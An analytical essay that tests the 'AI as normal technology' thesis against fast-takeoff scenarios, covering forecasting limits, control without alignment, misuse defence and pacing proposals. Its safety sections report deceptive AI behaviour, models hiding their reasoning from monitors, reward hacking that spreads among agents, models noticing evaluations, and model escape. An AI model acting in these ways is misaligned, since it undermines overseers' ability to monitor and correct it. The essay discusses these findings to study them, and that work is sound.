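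A comparison between AI and people with tools has to fix the tools at a certain date. Otherwise AI could hardly ever win, because a team that may use the newest AI can always copy its answer. Kapoor and Narayanan set no such date when they say they see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people acting with the help of AI. Their claim can be true even where the people contribute nothing. They acknowledge that in chess the human partner "can hardly do better than simply deferring to AI".

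Their objection no longer applies once the baseline is fixed, and they seem to agree. In the same part of the essay, they accept that AI capabilities are likely to increase indefinitely and call it irrelevant whether those capabilities are superhuman. They also describe modern humans as in a sense "superintelligent" compared with people before technology. So they can make sense of one group being vastly more capable than another, which is all the restated takeoff requires.

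### Tools, biology and irreducible error

The ceiling claim is more promising, because it is about what AI could do. It starts from the idea that human ability depends far more on learning and tools than on biology. AI is one of those tools, so better AI also makes people more able. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan describes a race between people who use AI and AI acting alone. He thinks people can win, and calls the goal "co-superintelligence".

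This argument does not imply that progress will be slow. Evolution takes many generations to change a brain, whereas a company can replace a software tool overnight. If ability comes mostly from tools, a sudden improvement in the tools could raise it very quickly.

The ceiling therefore has to come from the tasks themselves. Kapoor and Narayanan call it "irreducible error", meaning error that nobody can avoid because the outcome they want to predict or influence is partly random. They expect AI to far surpass people at relatively few real-world cognitive tasks, and they think human performance on many others is already close to the limit. In support they cite a 2020 paper by Matthew Salganik and colleagues, who measured how well a large collaboration of scientists could predict people's life outcomes. That is a fair example of a hard prediction problem, but we can't infer from it how many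 other tasks are similar.

For forecasting, we can define irreducible error exactly. A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and what happened, with 1 for an event that occurred and 0 for one that did not. Lower is better. If an event's true chance is p and a forecaster says q, then:

expected Brier score = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

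No forecaster can reduce the p(1 − p) part. For an event with a 70% chance, it is 0.21, and a forecaster who says 80% adds only 0.01 to that. A skilled forecaster's score can therefore look poor even when there is almost nothing left to improve.

But nobody observes p, and it depends on what the forecaster knows. Suppose public polls give a candidate a 60% chance, so the irreducible part is 0.24. A better survey would show that the chance is really 90% in half of such races and 30% in the other half. For a forecaster with that survey, the irreducible part is 0.09 in the first half and 0.21 in the second, or 0.15 on average.

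Narayanan and Kapoor accept this. They write that the irreducible error of forecasting isn't fixed, that better polling lowers it, and that AI-enabled research might help train better forecasters. This is part of their complaint that critics mistake their view of human ability for a biological one. They ask whether Scott Alexander thinks they believe a time traveller from the savanna could predict elections. They do claim that forecasting is unlike chess, where huge amounts of calculation give AI a decisive advantage. In their view, a trained team with fairly simple software can get nearly all the accuracy that the data allow.

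The reply disposes of the argument from evolution, but the AI Futures Project had another argument that doesn't depend on biology. It suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor would have put the limit of forecasting at professional pundits in 1980, at individual "superforecasters" in 2010, and at teams of superforecasters without software in 2020. Superforecasters are the small group of people with exceptional records whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock identified. Each supposed limit turned out to be too low, and better data can't explain all of the improvement. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study in which superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were as good at telling what would happen as regular forecasters looking 60 days ahead. The regular forecasters were evidently far from the limit, though they could not have learned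 this from their own scores.

### Forecasting contests

Kapoor and Narayanan drew a testable prediction from the ceiling claim. They wrote in April 2025 that AI would not "meaningfully outperform" trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans worked in teams and had simple automated tools. They left open how to treat minor human weaknesses such as poor calibration (giving probabilities that are systematically too high or too low).

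At the time, AI was clearly behind. ForecastBench is an ongoing test of AI forecasts on questions whose answers nobody yet knows. In October 2025, Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported that the best model, GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101, against 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). The models were improving by about 0.016 a year, a rate at which they would match superforecasters in late 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028.

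Parity came a little early. In November 2025, the technical report *AIA Forecaster* described a system that statistically matched the superforecasters, though the report also calls ForecastBench relatively easy. By July 2026, several systems had matched them, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. One system, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters on questions from prediction markets, which often need judgement about unusual events. The institute still described the overall result as parity.

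This contest differs somewhat from the one Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind. The institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has to estimate statistically how they would have done on later questions. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the machines were being compared with an old sample of human forecasts. In *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, it adds that only some of the market questions resemble the geopolitical problems its clients ask about, while others concern things like the price of a commodity on a given day. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in making these objections, but both are sound.

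The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a closer match, in which a team of ten professional forecasters competes live against a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bots' score against the professionals in each season. Zero would be a tie, and a positive score would mean the bots had won.

| Season | Bot team's score | Significant win for the professionals |
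|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The prediction still held as of December 2026, because the bots had only tied the professionals, not outperformed them. Four of the professionals also individually beat every bot in the summer. Narayanan and Kapoor based their prediction on the view that human teams are near the limit. If they are right, the bots should stop improving at about the professionals' level instead of passing it. The bots gained almost 19 points between mid-2025 and spring 2026, and then only one. That slowdown is consistent with a limit, but two seasons of different questions are not enough to tell whether the bots have reached one or have only paused.

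Prediction markets give another hint of a limit on forecasting accuracy. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, examined the 527 forecasters, human and AI, that ForecastBench had tested by August. On market questions, each received the current market price and could have copied it. After a correction for the number of tests, none had demonstrably beaten the price. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. If the best people and the best machine both end up near the price, there may be little more to know. It may also be that both could do better and the sample was too small to show it.

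Some AI developers report that they do beat markets. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) describes meeting a founder whose AI had turned $35 into about $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. This result is impressive, but it is one of the best in Kalshi's history, so luck may have played a large part. Someone making fair bets has at most a 1 in 55,000 chance of multiplying their money 55,000-fold, and a market with enough reckless traders will produce a few such winners.

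In September 2026, AI bots finished first, second and fifth in the summer Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest. The Hindustan Times points out that the people who enter are not necessarily the world's best forecasters, and that the cup looks only about four months ahead, so it doesn't test forecasts over years. The winning bot's developer built it in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. This fits the idea that forecasting doesn't need an elaborate system, although the language model the bot used had cost its maker far more.

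Informed opinion has also shifted. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, withdrew his view of a year earlier that the best language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. He now thinks the models are close. That is still not enough to refute Narayanan and Kapoor.

### Persuasion against self-interest

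Kapoor and Narayanan make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest. This is hard to test because the people being persuaded must have something to lose. They discuss a 2024 study by Mary Phuong and colleagues, who had language models try to persuade volunteers. In some tests the volunteers only had to say whether they believed a claim, which required no sacrifice. In others they could give up a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do willingly. Neither kind of test comes close to showing that AI could talk someone into doing something dangerous, and Phuong and her colleagues did not present the study as social science.

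A proper test would have AI and trained human persuaders each try to get similar people to give up something they really want to keep. But experimenters can't ethically raise the stakes very far. So if AI proved better than people at changing political opinions, that would not refute the prediction, and if it failed to get volunteers to give up £20, that would hardly confirm it.

The theory behind the prediction is also weaker for persuasion than for forecasting. Forecasting has a ceiling because the future is partly random, but the obstacle in persuasion is another person's resistance, and no formula like p(1 − p) gives the least resistance that anyone could offer. The AI Futures Project asks whether someone who had seen only their native village could have predicted Steve Jobs or Ronald Reagan.

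Narayanan and Kapoor mention limited patience as a minor human weakness that the prediction might have to allow for, but it may not be minor. A con artist has to choose victims and eventually gives up on them, while an AI could keep up a friendly conversation with each of a million people for a year. If the AI managed to defraud people only because it never tired, the prediction might technically survive, but the harm to the victims would be the same.

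### Weather

In his keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan used weather to explain the ceiling on performance. Weather is chaotic, so predicting it precisely a year ahead is basically impossible, however clever the forecaster. He said a surprising number of tasks are like this, with inherent limits that "we are pretty much already at".

The first half of this is right, and simple arithmetic explains it. In a chaotic system, small errors grow roughly exponentially. If errors double every d days, a forecast that starts with error e stays useful until the error reaches some tolerable size E, so it lasts for:

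d × log₂(E / e) days

If d is 1.5 days and the starting error is a hundredth of the largest tolerable error, the forecast lasts about ten days. Making the starting measurements a thousand times more accurate would add only 15 days, and a forecast for a whole year would need a starting error of about one part in 10⁷³. The real atmosphere is more complicated, and forecasts of it become random after about 15 days.

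Forecasters may still have room to improve at shorter ranges. In the example above, halving the starting error would keep the forecast accurate for another day and a half. People in the path of a storm would value the extra time, even though a precise forecast for next year would still be impossible.

So weather forecasting is a good example of a task with a limit, but it doesn't support the claim that people are already at the limit on many other tasks. The limit on predicting political events is much harder to find. The Hindustan Times leaves open how far human and machine forecasters are from the most anyone could know about the future, and suggests that further progress in AI may help to show how far.

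### Speed and height

The conceptual argument doesn't limit how fast a takeoff happens or how capable AI becomes, because progress on a list of tasks doesn't depend on what anyone calls it. The claim that performance on some tasks has a ceiling does limit how good AI can get at those tasks. No AI will forecast the weather precisely a year ahead, and election forecasts probably have a similar limit, though how far ahead is unknown. This matters for scenarios in which a superintelligence wins by predicting what everyone will do.

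A limit on prediction matters less for what an AI could do without foresight. A builder can't predict next winter's storms but can still put up a house that withstands them. Narayanan and Kapoor define power as the ability to change one's surroundings, so a limit on how well an AI can predict events does not set a limit on its power as they define it.

A ceiling on the quality of AI's work also leaves room for a huge increase in quantity. Kapoor and Narayanan treat speed as an advantage only in tasks that need fast reactions or long chains of calculation, such as controlling a nuclear reactor. But forecasts from human superforecasters can take a week and cost more than $10,000, according to the Hindustan Times, while one AI company's forecasts take ten minutes and cost a few dollars. If they are equally accurate, the AI forecasts are about a thousand times faster and thousands of times cheaper.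 The growth models of a takeoff rely on this kind of advantage. They require AI that can do a researcher's work in ever greater amounts, but not AI that does it better than the best human ever could.

Many of the tasks that matter most for a takeoff have little irreducible error. Chance plays no part in whether a proof is valid, and in 2026 AI proved results that mathematicians had been unable to prove for decades. Making software more efficient also involves little irreducible error, and the gains since GPT-2 are hard to reconcile with researchers having already been near a limit. To use the ceiling as an argument against a fast takeoff, Narayanan and Kapoor would have to show that AI research resembles forecasting an election more than mathematics or programming.

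## Which safety and policy claims survive if the arguments fail

Even if none of these arguments rules out a fast takeoff, some of Narayanan and Kapoor's safety advice could still be right. They call their economic and safety arguments "largely different" and say a reader can coherently accept one set and not the other. The economic argument is that better AI does not remove the obstacles to its own adoption. The safety argument is mainly that people can control AI without first solving alignment, the problem of getting AI to act as its developers and users intend.

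"AI as Normal Technology" makes four main claims about safety and policy. The first is that people can keep control of AI without solving alignment. The second is that catastrophic misalignment is a "speculative" risk. The third is that the best protection against misuse comes downstream, from the people who defend computers, laboratories and other targets. The fourth is that resilience works better than restricting who has AI. We can test each claim by supposing in turn that AI spreads fast, that it can learn real-world skills without years of practice, that superintelligence is possible, and that capability jumps within months.

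### Control without alignment

In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor describe loss of control as a process with two steps. Rising capability gives AI systems more power, and that power leads to a loss of control. They accept that capability will probably keep rising. People who worry about superintelligence doubt that anyone can stop a very capable system from gaining power, so they try to make powerful systems benign. Narayanan and Kapoor want to intervene at the first step, by keeping capable systems from gaining enough power to cause a catastrophe.

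In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor take most of their methods for controlling AI from ordinary engineering. Under the "least privilege" rule from computer security, a system gets access only to what its task requires. A circuit breaker stops the system when it crosses a safety threshold. Designers can make its actions reversible, and a simpler, more reliable AI can monitor a more capable one. Narayanan and Kapoor don't want a person to approve every action, because that person would soon start approving actions without checking them, or companies that required approval would lose to less careful competitors. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan compares the worker of the future to a crane operator, who controls a machine that does the heavy lifting.

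Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their September 2025 guide that control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard". In April, however, they had said only that the control problem would be much more tractable if AI will not be meaningfully more capable than people who have AI to help them. The rule that nobody should give AI catastrophic power is sensible whether or not that condition holds. But their judgement that the rule is easy to follow depends on the condition, and would have to be dropped if superintelligence were possible.

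Fast diffusion would cause a different problem. Narayanan and Kapoor expect an AI to prove itself in minor jobs before anyone trusts it with major ones. In their example, a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignores traffic laws or tries to steal the paperclips, and its owners shut it down and redesign it long before it runs anything important. This safeguard works only if enough time passes between the minor jobs and the major ones. They admit that regulators might act too late if adoption were very rapid, though in April 2025 they had seen no such case in consequential work.

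If AI could learn real-world skills in the lab, its developers would no longer need years of small deployments, and the small failures that come with them might never happen. Customers could still choose to insist on a trial period.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect the market to help, since poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be worth buying. The self-driving companies Cruise and Uber had worse safety records than Waymo and fell behind it. This is fair evidence about products that fail visibly, but a system that behaved well until it had more power would sell well in the meantime. Narayanan and Kapoor consider such deception an engineering problem and expect AI to become better at detecting it as AI improves.

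The AI Futures Project agrees that control matters. In its own scenario, a mediocre control system helps humanity survive long enough to find something better. But it thinks control suits the early period, when AI is close to human level. It borrows a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens, in which a good password stops ordinary criminals but not Mossad, Israel's intelligence service. Spy agencies face opponents of that kind, so they also check whether their own staff are loyal, and the equivalent for AI is alignment.

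Narayanan and Kapoor's two-step chain suggests the reply that Mossad is dangerous because it has agents, money, equipment and a state behind it, as well as clever officers. On this view, if only an AI's good intentions prevent it from causing a catastrophe, people have already given it too much power, and giving it that much power is the failure to prevent. Bankless, which published *AI DEBATE*, a debate between Kokotajlo and Narayanan, also presents capability versus power as the crux.

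The reply works well against scenarios in which people hand power to AI, but less well against those in which AI takes it. In their 2025 debate, Narayanan told Cotra that safety should not rely on escape being difficult, and that people should assume every model can escape and copy itself. An escaped model would have only as much power as it could gain in the outside world, so the claim about control rests partly on the claim about downstream defence, which concerns how well banks, hospitals and power companies have protected themselves.

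Keeping control of AI is also difficult inside an AI company. In the Asterisk statement, both camps say that current AI should not have autonomous control over data centres or technology companies. But an AI that does most of a company's research needs access to its code and computers, and the company benefits from giving it that access.

Evidence from 2026 shows that control is possible but takes constant work. In the autumn, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for eleven days after a research model gained limited internet access. It reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it then cut frontier training off from the live internet and built a central system that can halt a job's output within 35 seconds. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend exactly these kinds of measures, which required no scientific breakthrough, although OpenAI adopted them only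 after a failure.

Monitoring is getting harder. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to. The institute thinks other methods cannot yet fully replace reading a model's reasoning. Using AI to watch AI also has problems. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (November 2026), Sumer Vaid found that agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate get away with it. They did not coordinate against people, which is the worse outcome Cotra had worried misaligned systems might produce, but the result is a reason not to assume that several copies will stop each other from cheating.

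A capability jump within months would make all of this harder, because engineers would have to fix each control before the next model arrived. Strict access limits already in place would still help, but controls that people planned to design once they understood the new system would come too late.

### Speculative risk

Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative when we don't know whether it is really zero and further research could tell us. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Further measurements then settled whether it would. They contrast this with nuclear war, where the uncertainty comes mostly from how events will unfold, so more observation would not remove it. They class catastrophic misalignment as speculative because it depends on assumptions about AI that research might confirm or refute.

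The AI Futures Project considers the distinction between risks like asteroid YR4 and risks like nuclear war incoherent. Anyone who knew the whole future would put the chance of nuclear war at 0% or 100% too. Forecasters also disagree about that chance. On Metaculus, a quarter of them put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 at 16% or less, and another quarter put it at 40% or more. And nobody has a precise model of whether AI will erode social trust, which Narayanan and Kapoor do treat as a serious concern. These are good objections to a sharp line between the two kinds of risk, but there is still a difference of degree, because astronomers could expect to settle the question about YR4 by looking, and nobody expects to settle the chance of nuclear war that way.

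Suppose a reader thinks there is a 5% chance that the assumptions behind catastrophic misalignment are true, and that disaster is certain if they are. That reader's risk estimate is 5%, as large as a 5% risk of nuclear war. Calling the misalignment risk speculative adds only that research could move the estimate to 0% or 100%, which is a reason to do the research soon. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend more research on risks. They also write that if AI is a normal technology, harms such as inequality and mass surveillance become far more important than catastrophic ones. That ranking is much less secure than the claim that misalignment risk is speculative.

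Waiting for research makes sense if it can be finished before the danger is upon us. Astronomers had seven years to study the asteroid YR4. A slow rise in capability might give AI researchers at least as long, but a takeoff within months would not. The case for waiting also depends on the tests being informative. The UK AI Security Institute found that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Unlike an asteroid, a model may behave differently if it suspects it is being tested.

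If superintelligence were possible, the risk would still be speculative in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense, because nobody would know whether such a system would be misaligned or could gain power. But they would lose one of their main reasons for thinking the true risk might be zero.

### Attack and defence

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that developers can make a model that nobody can misuse. A model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether the email will be used for marketing or fraud, because the harm comes from how the attacker combines tasks that are harmless on their own. They would rather rely on spam filters, safer browsers and trained staff. In biology, they favor screening orders for synthetic genetic material and tracking access to dangerous substances.

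The part of the safety case that deals with misuse is quite separate from slow diffusion. In their May 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan write that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". They base their view of misuse on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability.

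Slow diffusion actually makes that balance worse. A hospital that takes years to adopt AI for its patients may also take years to adopt it for its security. The time for which a defender is exposed is roughly:

time exposed = time the defender needs to fix its systems − head start over attackers

The figures below are invented, and a result below zero counts as zero.

| Defender | Time needed | Exposed with a 2-month head start | Exposed with a 5-month head start |
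|---|---|---|---|
| Software company | 1 month | 0 months | 0 months |
| Hospital | 12 months | 10 months | 7 months |
| Hospital that adopts twice as fast | 6 months | 4 months | 1 month |

If diffusion turned out to be fast, the case for downstream defence would get stronger, even though the economic case would fail. The table also shows that delaying attackers and helping defenders work well together. But if a new kind of attack appeared every three months and each took the hospital a year to fix, the hospital would never catch up.

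Kapoor and Narayanan's historical evidence comes from fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of strange inputs to find the ones that break it. For years, fuzzers have found flaws on a scale no person could match. Anyone could download them, yet they became core tools of defence, partly because defenders have deeper access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier transitions were painful, and that for a time teenagers could bring down major shopping sites. They think AI might upset the balance again, putting schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk.

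AI's ability to attack computers then rose quickly. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos, announced in April, found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. In December, the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that two OpenAI models had broken into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run. No model had beaten the institute's small, weakly defended test network until April.

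The need for real-world practice did little to slow this down. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) points out that cyber conflict is digital, so training and use are closely linked. In computer security, therefore, one of the four suppositions, that real-world feedback stops being a constraint, already came close to being true. Biology is different, because an attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill.

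None of this shows whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* collects nine arguments that attackers will have the advantage and nine that defenders will. Maschmeyer (2026), in *The AI Revolution in Cyber Conflict*, expects defenders to benefit because AI is good at detection and poor at deception, though that could change as models improve. Saxe, in *Exploits don't cause cyberattacks*, argues that most attackers have little reason to rush to new tools because they already get what they want through simple fraud and known flaws. This is a good reason not to expect a sudden flood of attacks, but it applies less to the few attackers with unusual aims or to a misaligned AI.

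In 2025 Narayanan told Cotra that he would change his mind if the balance in computer security shifted towards attackers as AI capability rose. In that case, he said, people should perhaps consider where to "apply the brakes". He wanted regular contests between automated attackers and defenders, like one that the US defence research agency DARPA ended in 2016. The institute's test network had no active defenders, so its results measure only attack, and a setup error had given the models extra access. Without measurements of both attack and defence, nobody can say whether the balance has shifted.

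Superintelligence would weaken the case for downstream defence but might not defeat it, because defenders could have superintelligent help too. The AI Futures Project replies that if the attackers' AI and the defenders' AI are both misaligned, "then there is no defense". In its scenario, American and Chinese systems that should be fighting each other make a deal instead. Downstream defence therefore needs some AI that defenders can trust, which brings back part of the alignment problem.

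### Resilience and restriction

By resilience, Narayanan and Kapoor mean society's capacity to absorb a shock and limit the harm. They sort the measures into four groups:

- protecting the foundations of democracy, such as a free press and fair labour markets
- building the capacity to respond, for example through research, transparency rules and technical expertise in government
- direct protections such as early warning systems, incident reporting and legal protection for whistleblowers
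- spreading AI and control over it more widely, through competition, open releases of models, wide access for defenders and several regulators instead of one

Kapoor and Narayanan describe the first three groups as "no regret" policies that help whatever happens to AI. This seems right, since none of them requires a takeoff to be unlikely. But the policies take time to build, so a sudden jump in capability might come before they were ready, and Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government has done little so far. Incident reporting also has gaps. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that American state laws may be poorly suited to some serious incidents and that the European reporting duty has key limitations.

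Spreading AI more widely is riskier, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that it could make a superintelligence harder to control. They advise governments to pursue it cautiously and be ready to change course. This is reasonable if AI advances slowly, but nobody can recall a model once people around the world have downloaded it. Governments would need a warning before the dangerous release, and they might not get one if a takeoff happened within months.

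The normal-technology view's main practical argument against restricting AI is that restrictions cannot achieve much. The knowledge needed to build AI is widespread, and freely available models are only months behind the best ones, so restrictions delay others by a few months at most. But how much a few months matter depends on how fast AI is improving. If the efficiency of AI software doubles every year, a four-month lead makes the leader's software about 26% more efficient than its rivals'. If it doubles every month, the same lead makes it sixteen times as efficient. A few months could matter a great deal during a takeoff, so this part of the argument against restriction holds only if progress is fairly slow.

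Their other objections don't depend on the speed of progress. If everyone relies on a few models, one flaw can affect them all, as it did when worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Governments also lose legitimacy when they limit freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people reject. The AI Futures Project replies that spreading AI beyond anyone's control can make it harder for governments to respond. It asks whether sanctions on terrorists would be easier to tighten with a few large banks or with thousands of cryptocurrencies. Both sides have a point, because concentration makes it easier to act quickly but makes a single mistake more harmful.

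### The claims under each supposition

The table shows the effect of each supposition separately. In a real takeoff, several would probably hold at once, and together they would weaken the claims more than any one would alone.

| Claim | AI spreads fast | Real-world practice no longer limits AI | Superintelligence is possible | Capability jumps within months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People should deny AI catastrophic power | Stands | Stands | Stands | Stands |
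| Doing so without alignment is not especially hard | Weakens: shorter trials | Weakens: fewer early failures | Falls | Falls, unless controls are already in place |
| Catastrophic misalignment is a speculative risk | Stands | Stands | Stands | Stands |
| It can wait for more evidence | Weakens | Weakens | Weakens | Falls |
| Misuse is best met downstream | Gets stronger if defenders adopt AI too | Little change for computers; weakens for biology | Weakens: defenders need AI they can trust | Weakens, most of all for slow defenders |
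| "No regret" resilience measures are worth having | Stands | Stands | Stands | Stands, but they may come too late |
| Spreading AI is better than restricting it | Stands | Weakens | Falls, or needs a new argument | Weakens: a release is irreversible, and a short lead matters more |

### The proposals to pace AI development

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In November Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside AI companies and let the government block risky training. Companies would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a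 general pause. Later that month Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI suggested that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and raise them only after showing adequate safeguards, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

Narayanan and Kapoor already support some of this. In the Asterisk statement they call for independent audits during and after training, and in May 2026 they wrote that testing models before release could give defenders more time. The power to block training and the compulsory wait conflict most with their earlier arguments.

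Their May essay replied to Thompson (2026), who thought in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* that AI's dangers might justify extraordinary regulation. They listed three features that make a government intervention extraordinary: it acts on harms that have not yet happened, it burdens people who are not directly responsible for them, and it bypasses the normal process of government. Amodei's proposal clearly has the first feature. It has the second if the worry is misuse by customers, but not if it is that a company will lose control of its own model. It lacks the third, because Amodei wants Congress to pass a law.

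How much the wait slows AI progress depends on whether there is a takeoff. Suppose the wait is 75 days and all work on the next model stops until it ends, which overstates the delay. If progress is ordinary and a much stronger model would otherwise arrive every year, five generations take about six years instead of five, or about a fifth longer. In a very fast takeoff, where one would otherwise arrive every month, five generations take about 17 months instead of five, or about three and a half times as long.

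Even people who expect a takeoff can oppose pacing. They might fear that only careful companies would slow down, or that the leading companies would use the rules against smaller rivals. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". The limits could also be badly designed. OpenAI suggested measuring capability by how well a model predicts text, but Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that companies could easily game this measure.

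By contrast, the objection that a few months are not worth the trouble depends on a takeoff being unlikely. If the rule does 1 unit of harm whatever happens and prevents 50 units of harm in a takeoff, it is worth having whenever the chance of a takeoff is above 2%. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust such calculations because nobody can justify the numbers. They prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, if the assumptions behind them are wrong. A short wait does fairly well by that standard, because it does little harm when progress is slow and helps when progress is fast. A lasting power to block training does worse, because a government could abuse it for decades even if no takeoff ever came.
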